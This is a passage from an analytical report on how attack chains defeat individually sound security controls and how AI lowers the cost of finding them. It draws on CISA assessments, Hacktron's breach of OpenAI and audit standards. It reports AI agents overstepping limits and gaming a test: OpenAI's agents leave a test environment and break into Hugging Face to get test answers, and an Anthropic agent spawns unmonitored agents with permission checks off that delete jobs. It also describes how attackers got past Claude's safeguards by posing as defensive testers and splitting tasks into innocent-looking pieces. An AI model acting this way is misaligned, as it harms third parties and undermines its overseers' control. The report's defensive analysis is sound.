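| Administrator rights on that server | A mistake in the list of commands the web account could run as an administrator | Limits on the account: weak |
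| A way into the internal network, and out to the internet | Poor separation of public-facing and internal systems, and an internal relay open to machines that should not have had internet access | Network separation: weak. Limits on internet access: weak |
| Other users' keys and passwords | A shared file store on which staff had turned off a safe default setting to support some old systems | Access setting: weak (too broad). Passwords on the keys: absent |
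| Access to hundreds of Linux servers | The stolen keys | Login check: sound |
| Control of the server that manages Windows logins | A certificate from the file store, and a machine that kept the login tickets of everyone who connected to it | Ticket setting: weak (too broad) |
| Access to nearly any Windows machine | Credentials copied from that server | Login check: sound |

The software update was missing because managers had accepted the risk after the organisation's own security team warned them about the flaw. The security team later got support for a web application firewall to compensate, but left it in a mode that recorded attacks without blocking them, which an inspector who checked only whether the firewall existed would have missed.

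Defenders began hunting for intruders after CISA formally notified the organisation of the web server's flaw. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they reduced the red team's access to four machines. They also noticed that somebody was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods, which led them to a server the team was using to reach sensitive systems.

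They missed nearly everything the team did on Windows machines. One group of old machines had no security product, and the team stayed there undetected until the end. Somebody had disabled the alert for new accounts with full control of the network before the team created such an account.

Partway through, the red team and its contacts at the organisation agreed that the defenders would stop removing the team's access and only report what they saw. The later steps therefore show that the paths existed, but the team might not have completed them if the defenders had kept removing its access.

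Some controls held throughout. The team tried and failed to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts. Administrators used separate accounts for their privileged work, which made it harder to gain higher privileges. The team reached a monitoring screen for the organisation's physical equipment, but never found a way to take over the equipment.

In a later exercise, the team tried to send one gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. A filter probably blocked the first attempt because of its size. The team then succeeded with blocks of 100 megabytes, and the organisation blocked the destination within hours. The filter may have worked as specified both times. A limit like this would still help somewhat to protect model weights, since each terabyte would take 10,000 such blocks.

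CISA ran the other assessment in 2023 on a large federal agency, without warning the defenders. It took over a group of servers through a flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. One link in that path came from a security control, the agency's vulnerability scanning. A mistake in how the scanning account ran commands let CISA capture its password, which opened every server in the group.

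The team couldn't get from those servers into the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials there, so it started again with a phishing email. Inside, it found a former employee's file of passwords, some of them unchanged for more than eight years. An identity management product blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but the agency hadn't enrolled all its accounts, and the team used some that weren't enrolled. Eventually the team moved through one partner organisation's systems to a computer at another. According to CISA, regular audits rarely identify or test paths between organisations, because of questions about ownership, legal agreements and what vendors will reveal.

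When CISA told the agency's security team about the intrusion, five months into it, nobody on the team appeared to be investigating. The division of work was partly to blame. The security team thought a parent organisation was monitoring the agency's DNS lookups, and didn't know that system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour.

### Hacktron's test against OpenAI, July 2026

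In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob of Hacktron describe the OpenAI test they carried out. They started from OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse.

The forum accepted image uploads and processed some of them with a widely used software library. The installed copy lacked certain security fixes, and the researchers used the resulting flaw to take control of the forum. The missing fixes and the lack of isolation for image processing both count as absent controls. Isolation would have limited what an attacker could do with the flaw, and Discourse added it two days later.

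People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Because OpenAI's sign-in system was misconfigured, whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there. The sign-in control was weak, and the damage spread beyond one product because other services trusted the same sign-in. This is a real example of the shared cause of failure that the previous section described.

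Several of those accounts belonged to OpenAI employees. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, treated the researchers as those employees, and an employee had connected Codex to the company's code repositories. The account check and the connection were both sound and worked as designed. A coding agent needs access to the code its user works on. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository.

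The sequence was short:

- **23 July:** The researchers began examining how the forum handled images.
- **25 July, 05:00 to 06:00 UTC:** They gained control of the forum.
- **25 July, 08:00 to 10:00:** They reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.
- **25 July, 13:30 to 15:30:** They opened the pull request, added it to their report and stopped testing.
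- **25 July, 22:49:** OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side, about 14 hours after the first report.
- **28 July:** Discourse published a security advisory.
- **1 September:** OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500.

The researchers say they went from initial discovery to repository access in less than 72 hours. That excludes earlier preparation. They had begun studying leading AI companies a few months before and already understood OpenAI's services well. They also had help from Anthropic's Claude models, and the next section covers the cost.

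OpenAI said its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum, and that the award was for the finding on OpenAI's side. A tester who followed those rules could not have demonstrated the whole chain.

Hacktron did not demonstrate access to model weights. The researchers said they might have been able to reach other connected services, such as Slack and email, but they didn't test this. How far an attacker could have gone from the repository depends on who has to approve a change and which automated jobs run before approval.

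AI systems can also assemble chains themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company's own agents combined several flaws to leave a test environment.

### How many of the controls were sound

The table counts each control on the four successful paths once. It leaves out the controls on Microsoft's repositories and the federal agency's path, which would add mostly failures.

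| Case | Sound | Weak: too broad | Weak: other faults | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| CISA, critical infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Hacktron and OpenAI | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All four | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 26 |

Nine of the 26 controls were sound, or 13 if permissions that were too broad count as sound. The other 13 were plain failures.

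All four paths depended on a plain failure at the start, such as a misconfigured firewall, a missing software update or an account without multifactor authentication. The sound controls mostly came later, and accepted credentials or access that the attacker had gained through a failure. Each path crossed at least two sound controls, and none of them stopped the attacker. These cases therefore support a weaker version of the idea behind attack chains, but not the strongest version, in which every control passes inspection and the attacker still gets through.

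The cases are also a good argument for ordinary maintenance. Multifactor authentication on one old account would probably have blocked the path Midnight Blizzard took. It might not have kept the group out, because the group had time to look for another way in, as CISA's red team did when its phishing failed.

The proportions are rough. The table counts the Linux login check once, although CISA's team passed it on many servers, and someone else might reasonably split or merge several other entries. Investigators also have more reason to write about broken controls than about login checks that worked, so the table probably undercounts the sound ones.

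According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Rest of the Cybersecurity Story*, which discusses the breach at the credit agency Equifax, an attack can succeed only if the needed controls were "defective or simply not in place" and somebody at a higher level overlooked the gap. On this view, no successful attack would count as having passed through sound controls alone.

It is hard to imagine a breach that would disprove this claim, because after any successful attack somebody can think of a control that would have stopped it and call that control needed. At Microsoft, it might be a rule that test applications can't have access to the corporate environment. For the invented developer, it would be a separate service account for evaluation jobs. The claim is useful as advice to look for gaps at higher levels of management, but it doesn't help an auditor whose checklist never included the control.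 The auditor needs to know whether anyone had specified the control before the attack.

### Which steps succeed in CISA's yearly assessments

Four cases are a small sample, but CISA also publishes yearly statistics from a larger set of assessments, in which its staff test an organisation's defences and record what worked. CISA and the US Coast Guard carried out 143 of these in the 2023 fiscal year (CISA, 2024). The testers made 41% of their successful first entries through valid accounts, meaning real accounts that they managed to log in to.

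CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) reports 145 assessments and ranks phishing links second among techniques, at about 26%. No lower-ranked technique exceeded 10%, including attacks on flaws in public-facing software.

CISA calls these figures success rates, but the percentages within each step add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of the successes. The figure for valid accounts doesn't mean that testers who tried one got in 41% of the time.

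These numbers support the idea of chains through sound controls less strongly than they may seem to. A login check works correctly when it admits a valid account, but CISA's category includes administrator accounts with unchanged default passwords and former employees' accounts that were never removed. In 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers cracked passwords to reach accounts with control of the whole Windows network. As in the four cases, these are plain failures one step before a sound login check.

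The statistics can't show how often an entire path was free of plain failures, because CISA gives each organisation the details of its own attack path but publishes figures only for each step separately. Valid accounts provided 41% of entries and 42% of the methods testers used to keep their access, but the figures don't show how often both occurred in the same assessment. Separate failure rates for two layers of defence likewise don't show how often both layers fail together. Publishing even a few dozen anonymised paths would answer the question much better.

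CISA's testers also look for "the easiest and most opportunistic means" of getting in, so the figures describe easy paths. Testers who found a default password at one organisation would have little reason to look for a path through its permissions, but an organisation with no default passwords might still have such a path.

The figures are from 2023, before AI made offensive skills much more widely available. CISA has since released a review for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but it is about the root causes of insecure software, according to *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a page from NASCUS, an association of American credit union regulators.

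### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Investigators know where an attack ended and can work backwards. Every control the attacker passed then looks like a mistake, including some that nobody would have questioned before the attack.

A study of the Capital One attack by Novaes Neto and colleagues lists 61 points at which one of 20 items from the NIST framework could have helped, and labels all of them as failures. In most cases, its evidence that a control failed is that the attack succeeded. For example, it lists monitoring for unauthorised activity at all seven stages of the attack, as it would for almost any intrusion that went unnoticed. The researchers worked from outside the bank, relied partly on job advertisements to establish that it used the framework, and couldn't find out what its auditors had done.

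Evidence from before an attack is more convincing. The critical infrastructure organisation's security team had reported the web server flaw before the attack, so calling it a failure doesn't depend on hindsight. Novaes Neto and colleagues also cite press reports that Capital One bought intrusion detection software around late 2017 and still hadn't finished installing it more than a year later. According to those reports, somebody had raised the delay with the internal auditors.

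There is no similar public evidence that anyone had questioned the old test application at Microsoft or the access role assigned to Capital One's firewall. In both cases the problem was an overly broad permission, so the lack of known warnings fits the suggestion that such permissions are harder to recognise in advance than missing updates. It is only weak evidence, though, because companies rarely publish internal warnings.

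The choice of cases introduces other biases. Novaes Neto and colleagues chose Capital One partly because so much information about it was public, whereas most reports of data breaches in 2018 and 2019 lacked technical detail. Microsoft described its own breach and decided what to disclose. CISA chooses which assessments to turn into public lessons. Hacktron sells security services and would have had much less reason to publish a blog post about a failed attempt on OpenAI.

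More importantly, the attacker succeeded in all four cases. To judge how well sound controls protect an organisation, we would also need to know about attackers who met such a control and gave up, and hardly anyone publishes those attempts. The CISA assessments are a partial exception because they include failures, such as the blocked phishing files and the passwords the team couldn't crack.

Plain failures are probably overrepresented as well, because attackers and testers take the easiest route available. An intruder has little need to find a subtle combination of permissions when an organisation has an unpatched server on the internet. If an AI developer had fixed its plain failures, the remaining attack paths would be those that don't depend on one. None of these four cases involves an organisation in that position.

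## The cost of finding a chain, and how AI lowers it

Most organisations know about more weaknesses than they can fix, so they accept the risk from minor ones. For a long time this was fairly safe. An attacker who needed three minor weaknesses to do harm had to find all three, realise that they could be combined, and try the combination on a live network without anyone noticing. Few people could do that, and most of those who could had easier or more valuable targets.

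### Why the search was expensive

Suppose an attacker has to get through four steps, with 20 plausible moves at each, only one of which leads any further. That makes 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences. The attacker doesn't need to try them all, because they can usually tell whether a move has worked. Going one step at a time takes at most 80 tries, and 42 on average.

But any try might raise an alarm. If each try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, someone who picks moves at random finishes unnoticed only about 14% of the time. An expert who finds the right move on the second try at every step needs eight tries, and finishes unnoticed about 66% of the time. Expertise therefore made an attack less likely to be detected, as well as faster. An attacker could also practise on a private copy of the target's software, where failures alert nobody, but that could take a specialist weeks.

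### Which parts AI makes cheaper

AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps and act on the results, have made it much easier to practise attacks in private. For example, the forum software in Hacktron's test against OpenAI is public, so the researchers could study their own copy. Cornelißen (2026) describes the sequence in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*. On 23 July, Claude Opus 4.8 found the missing security fix. The next day it built an attack that worked only with a standard memory protection switched off, and several more sessions failed to get past that protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same evening. Within three hours the new model had an attack that worked on a local computer, and by morning the researchers had one that worked through an image upload.

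In *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, Bradbury (2026) sees the change as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing. The change is also a problem for anyone who accepts risks. On the afternoon of 24 July, a careful defender using the best model available to the researchers might have concluded that the flaw was too hard to exploit. That conclusion was wrong by the next morning, although the forum had not changed.

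AI also makes an attack easier to reuse. Hacktron later tested other services that used the same image library. The models usually adapted the attack to a new target in one or two days, without knowing which version of the library the target ran.

Attempts against a live target still risk detection, but the risk may be lower than defenders hope. Cornelißen reports that the researchers uploaded thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the targets' image processing. As far as Hacktron knows, only the shopping platform Shopify noticed.

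In this case, AI contributed least to choosing the path. rootxharsh and colleagues, who had studied OpenAI for months, went after the forum because they suspected that its sign-in link would lead to other OpenAI services. That idea turned a flaw in an image library into the start of a chain. They said that skilled human guidance remained important.

### What a search costs in tokens

Several sources report what this kind of work costs. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports measurements of agents attacking QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. Anthropic had agents search smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* quotes the cost of a long search through the OpenBSD operating system. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* covers an earlier project by Mohan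 Pedhapati, one of the three Hacktron researchers. Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's figure for the OpenAI test.

| What the money bought | Cost of AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run of 30 million tokens against QuickJS | About $30 | Heelan |
| A search of 2,849 smart contracts, which found two unknown flaws | $3,476 | Anthropic |
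| About 1,000 agent runs, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Vauda |
| An attack chain against the outdated browser inside the chat app Discord | $2,283 | Security Affairs |
| Hacktron's chain into OpenAI | Under $3,000 | Kanchwala |

The smart contract search produced attacks worth $3,694 in simulation, barely more than the search cost. But it cost only about $1.22 per contract, and nearly all of the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing. That amount would buy very little of a human specialist's time. Because failed searches cost so little, an attacker doesn't need to be good at guessing where to look.

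These prices leave out people's time. Pedhapati's Discord project took a week of back and forth with the model, and the OpenAI test involved three skilled researchers, whose time was probably worth far more than the tokens. The table also mainly covers finding and exploiting software flaws, and includes little on the cost of finding a path through permissions that somebody approved.

### Exercises on a simulated company network

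The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far models get through a long chain. Its exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the exercise would take people 20 hours.

Progress has been fast. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

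Later in 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the exercise to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed the exercise in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with much confidence. The more important difference is that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so people can run it on their own machines, where no company can watch for misuse or close their accounts.

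AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. At the price Heelan paid for Claude Opus 4.5, 100 million tokens would cost about $100. Even if a stronger model costs several times as much, an attempt would be cheap for a task that takes a person 20 hours.

However, the network had no live defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts, so the chance of getting caught on each try was zero. The evaluators also gave the models their initial access and made the network vulnerable on purpose. If each of the 32 steps had carried a 5% chance of detection and removal, Mythos Preview's 30% success rate would have fallen to about 6% (0.3 × 0.95³²), and lower still if failed tries also risked detection.

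Mythos Preview also failed to complete another AISI exercise, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the equipment, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once the model had access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans exercises with active monitoring and real-time response, which should be much more informative about organisations like the frontier AI developers.

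### How attackers have used AI

Real campaigns face defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

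People chose the targets and built the framework that ran the agent. The agent then explored the networks, tested for flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The agent sometimes invented credentials, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Trying a made-up password on a live system also produces a failed login, which defenders can look for.

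To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers pretended to be doing defensive testing and split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. If a safeguard on an AI model checks each request separately, an attack chain can get past it much as it gets through a network.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most were using Claude to prepare attacks, and 69% were developing tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network.

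Between the first and second halves of the year, use shifted towards work after initial access:

- Account discovery, which means finding out what accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9%.
- Automated removal of stolen data rose by 6.2%.
- Tool development fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%.

These changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose more sharply, from 33% to 56%. But Anthropic designed the rating, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also analysed only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent everyone who misuses Claude.

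Their most relevant finding is that the espionage group from September 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because its framework let the agent combine the techniques and decide what to do next. A count of techniques doesn't capture this, just as a list of severity scores doesn't show how an attacker could form a chain.

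Such frameworks have since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the approach. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group, whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until they didn't. Attackers like these used to need some skilled work to get past a new detection rule. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what attackers can do more than what they usually do.

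### What still favours defenders

Many security professionals think the alarm is excessive. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes several who argue that known measures can largely control the threat from AI agents. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, lists limiting permissions, monitoring agents and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within a year, partly because it didn't explain how the swarm would evade law enforcement.

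They are probably right about the most extreme scenarios, but an attacker can steal an AI developer's weights without taking over the internet. Their argument also depends on organisations using the known measures, and even well-funded ones often fail to do so, as the previous section showed.

An incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, supports both sides. OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for the answers to a hacking test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says they collected credentials and used ordinary misconfigurations to reach the production database, where they found the answers. It cites a Bloomberg report that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion. But when its security team asked Claude models to help analyse the logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained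 live attack commands.

Defenders can also search for chains first. They can give an agent the full configuration, which an attacker has to discover piece by piece, and they don't have to avoid setting off alarms. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real issues. The advantage lasts only if defenders fix problems as quickly as they find them, and so far AI has sped up the search more than the decisions about which permissions people can do without.

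### Accepting low-severity findings

Suppose a company has accepted 40 minor findings, which form 9,880 possible sets of three. If a specialist charged $100 to check whether each set forms an attack chain, checking them all would cost $988,000, about what RAND allows an SL3 attacker for a whole operation. If AI could check each set for $1.22, the price of having it check one smart contract, the total would be about $12,000, close to the SL2 budget. A real attacker would skip most of the sets, and judging a combination of network weaknesses may well cost more than reading a contract. But even at ten times the price, AI would cost far less than the specialist.

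A finding that had a CVSS base score of 3 when the company accepted it will still score 3 after AI has made it far easier to combine with other findings. If the company reviews its accepted risks only when their scores change, it won't revisit that finding.

Most minor findings still lead nowhere, so fixing all of them would take staff time that has better uses. It makes more sense to decide whether to accept a finding based on what it would give an attacker next, and to let each acceptance expire. A few months seems reasonable given how quickly models improve, and the release of a much stronger model is a good reason to review the finding sooner.

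Cheaper searches matter most where the difficulty of finding a chain was the main protection. A leading state could already pay specialists to study one AI developer for a year, so cheaper searches add relatively little to what it can do. They add much more for a criminal group or a single person with a few thousand dollars. A developer that accepted the risk from a finding because only a state would bother to exploit it should check whether that is still true.

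Accepting a finding is also safer when an attacker has to make noisy attempts on a live system that somebody is watching. In the invented developer's build service, however, an attacker with the engineer's account could read the existing build jobs, work out what the service account can reach and prepare the edit in private. The first unusual event might be the upload of the weights to a storage provider that the company had approved.

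## Why control-by-control audits miss attack paths

The hypothetical developer could probably produce a clean auditor's report. Large customers often ask for one before they buy, because they can't inspect a supplier themselves. Most of these reports come from control-by-control audits, in which an auditor checks each control against its own requirement and adds up the results. A company can pass such an audit and still leave attackers a path to its most valuable data, and the auditor's notes may contain nearly every fact needed to find that path.

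### From requirement to evidence to finding

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the general criteria for SOC 2 reports, which are common among companies that sell online services. Each company writes its own controls to meet the criteria. One criterion requires companies to consider "the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties" when managing access. Least privilege means giving each user only the access their work needs. A company might meet the criterion by having managers review their staff's access every quarter. The auditor asks for records of some of those reviews and reports the test next to its result, usually "no exceptions noted" for a pass. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

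ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and explains which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it has adopted or left out. An auditor from a certification body then samples records, interviews staff and writes up a "nonconformity" wherever practice departs from the standard or from the company's own rules. A certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in the years between.

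The steps are most explicit in SP 800-53A, the NIST guide to assessing the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for US federal agencies. The catalogue's least privilege control, for instance, allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". SP 800-53A turns this into a statement that an assessor must find true or false. The assessor has three methods:

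- examine documents and settings, such as the list of who has which permissions
- interview the people who decide what access each task needs
- test the mechanism that enforces the permissions

The assessor then records one of two findings, "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and moves on to the next statement.

### Auditing the invented developer

Suppose a conscientious auditor visits the invented developer and tries out every control instead of relying on paperwork.

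| Control | What its specification asks | What happens in the test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login check | Admit only people with valid credentials | A wrong password and an expired one both fail. The engineer's credentials work. | Pass |
| Contractor accounts | Give accounts only to contractors with a current contract | Every account matches a contract. A former contractor can't log in. | Pass |
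| Build-job permissions | Let only people on the approved list edit build jobs | A salesperson can't edit a job. The engineer and the contractor can. | Pass |
| Build service | Run only jobs that approved people have written | The service rejects an unapproved job and runs the engineer's job under its service account. | Pass |
| Weight store | Release weights only to listed accounts, each with a documented reason | The store turns away an unlisted account. An evaluation job loads a model. | Pass |
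| Egress filter | Block every destination except the approved storage provider | Uploads to ten other destinations fail. An upload to the provider succeeds. | Pass |

These tests are worth doing. At Capital One they might have revealed the misconfigured firewall, and at CISA's critical infrastructure organisation they would have shown that the web application firewall recorded attacks without blocking them. The invented developer's controls have no such faults, so testing them in operation only confirms that they do what their owners intended.

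But the auditor has now watched the engineer edit a build job, the build service run it, the service's account read the weights, and a machine inside the network upload a file to the approved provider. These are the steps of the attack, except for the phishing. The auditor saw them in separate tests, perhaps weeks apart, and recorded each as a pass because it matched the specification. Given the same observations and the two footholds, a program applying the rules in the section on attack graphs would derive the whole path in four rounds.

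A Type 2 audit would also sample the year's records, which is a reasonable way to find a careless process but a poor way to find a single malicious edit. Suppose staff edited build jobs 400 times, and 20 of the edits lacked the required approval. An auditor who checks 25 edits at random has about a 73% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If an attacker made one of the 400 edits, the chance that the sample includes it is about 6%. Even if the auditor checked that edit, it would pass because it came from an account on the approved list.

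The least privilege requirement is the one most likely to cause the developer trouble. An auditor who checked each build job could fairly find that the build service's account has more access than most jobs need, while one who looked at the account as a whole would see a documented need and pass it. NIST's wording supports the stricter reading, since each build job is a process acting on behalf of whoever wrote it. In practice, though, the evidence is often a list of accounts with a reason beside each one, which leads to the lenient reading.

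### Why the path never becomes a finding

These audits assign every finding to a control, but the mistake at the invented developer is in an assumption that connects two controls, and no single control is at fault. The weight store's owners assumed that only people entitled to the weights could direct the build service's account. Someone testing the weight store can't check this, because the answer is in the list of people who may edit build jobs, and whoever tests that list has no reason to think about weights.

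Auditors rarely compare controls with one another unless one fails. They then look for a compensating control, another safeguard that covers the same risk, and may accept the failure if they find one. When two controls both pass, an auditor has little reason to ask what they allow in combination.

Each audit also covers only a defined area. A federal agency draws a boundary around each system and assesses what is inside it, and an ISO 27001 certificate covers only the scope that the company defined. A SOC 2 report may use the carve-out method, which leaves out a supplier's controls and states what the company expects the supplier to do. Leaving them out is sensible because a cloud provider can't admit a separate auditor for each customer. In the invented developer's case, its auditor confirms that uploads go only to the approved provider, and the provider's auditor confirms that customers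 can upload files to their own accounts. Both reports are correct, but the stolen weights pass from the area covered by one report to the area covered by the other.

CISA made a similar complaint after its test of the federal agency, where the red team had moved through one partner organisation to another. AI developers also have boundaries with other organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's service. They used the key to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Using a model is much less serious than copying it, but the case shows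 that access can begin with a supplier's staff. An audit of the developer alone might not cover them.

Another problem is that auditors rate each finding separately. Suppose a stricter auditor did record some concerns about the hypothetical developer, and the developer accepted each one as low risk.

| Finding | Why the developer accepted it |
|---|---|
| The build service's account can read the weights even when a job doesn't need them | Only approved people can edit build jobs |
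| A contractor can edit build jobs without a second person's review | Build jobs only test software, and the weights are in a separate store |
| The egress filter can't tell the company's storage account from a stranger's | Build machines don't hold anything sensitive |

Reading the rows together shows that each reason, though plausible alone, is undermined by another finding. The first reason relies on the list of approved people, and the second finding shows how weakly the developer supervises someone on that list. The second and third reasons both depend on build jobs having no access to the weights, which the first finding contradicts. But the three findings probably have different owners, who may have accepted them in different years. A register of accepted risks sorted by severity would show them as three minor entries with nothing to connect them.

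*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's blog post about the company document of the same name, describes a 2026 accident at Anthropic that came from a combination of this sort, though no attacker was involved. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The missing logs, the old instructions and the access to the cluster would each have looked less serious alone.

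The same document describes a fault that could mislead an auditor more directly. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that should block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anyone reviewing that record would have seen no sign of the problem for eleven months, across roughly 133 million exchanges. Auditors can detect this kind of common-cause failure, which affects both a control and the evidence about it, by sending the control something it should block.

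Finally, each control has an owner who can explain it, but nobody in this process is responsible for determining whether an outsider could obtain the weights through a path across six controls. An auditor could still ask, but answering would take knowledge and authority from several teams, and the standard form has nowhere to record the answer.

### The auditors' reply

An experienced auditor would object that this describes bad auditing more than bad standards. All three standards tell organisations to think about the system as a whole.

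SP 800-53 requires a risk assessment that identifies "threats to and vulnerabilities in the system", even for the least sensitive federal systems. It also has a control for penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in, with an optional addition for red team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational systems". Another optional addition comes close to covering attack chains. Under it, organisations combine the results of their vulnerability scanners to look for "multi-vulnerability and multi-hop attack vectors".

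ISO 27001 requires a company to identify risks from "the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability" of the information within its scope. For an AI developer, theft of the model weights is an obvious example, and the developer could start there and work backwards, as in an attack graph. When a company sets its scope, it must also consider "interfaces and dependencies" between its activities and those of other organisations. SOC 2 includes a criterion that the company "identifies risks to the achievement of its objectives across the entity", and the AICPA's guidance mentions penetration testing as one way for managers to evaluate their controls.

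The objection is largely right. The standards allow a company to search for attack paths, and one that chose a narrow scope, or tested only its public website, can't blame ISO for what it missed. But the provisions help only to a limited extent.

Some of them are optional. NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Penetration testing is only in the high baseline. Red team exercises and the search for multi-hop attacks aren't in any of them, so an organisation gets those only if it adds them. The multi-hop provision also works from scanner results. It might have connected the flaws in CISA's assessments, but a scanner that looks for software flaws would find nothing on the invented developer's path, which consists entirely of approved permissions.

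Auditors can also treat a system-level requirement as just another checklist item. They can confirm that the company has a risk assessment, that an executive signed it and that someone updated it this year, without judging whether it considered the build service. Likewise, a penetration test of the public website can satisfy a penetration testing requirement even if the testers never tried to reach the weights. To learn anything about attack paths from such a test, a customer would have to ask where the testers started, what they were trying to reach and which systems were off limits.

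Auditors have a good reason to check controls one at a time. Customers want to compare suppliers, so two competent auditors who visit the same company should reach about the same result. They can do that when checking whether a former contractor's account still works. The result of a search for attack paths depends much more on who is searching and for how long, and a failed search doesn't prove that no path exists. An auditor who has to sign an opinion will prefer questions with a definite answer.

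Control-by-control audits also address a large part of the problem. Half of the controls in the four documented cases had simply failed, and all four attack paths began with a failed control. An organisation that studied attack paths instead of checking its controls would probably become less secure. But a clean audit is not evidence that nobody can reach the target.

### Anthropic's controls and audits

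Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects its model weights, so it is a useful case of what such information can show. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in the company's own safety policy that is separate from RAND's SL3, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

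The company began with six attack vectors. Four are ways in: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, and cloud systems. The fifth is gaining further permissions and the sixth is getting data out. This order resembles an attack chain, so the threat model did consider how an intrusion develops. Anthropic then introduced more than 100 new controls and described a few of them in detail:

- **Egress bandwidth controls** limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights.
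- **Two-party control** means that an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires.
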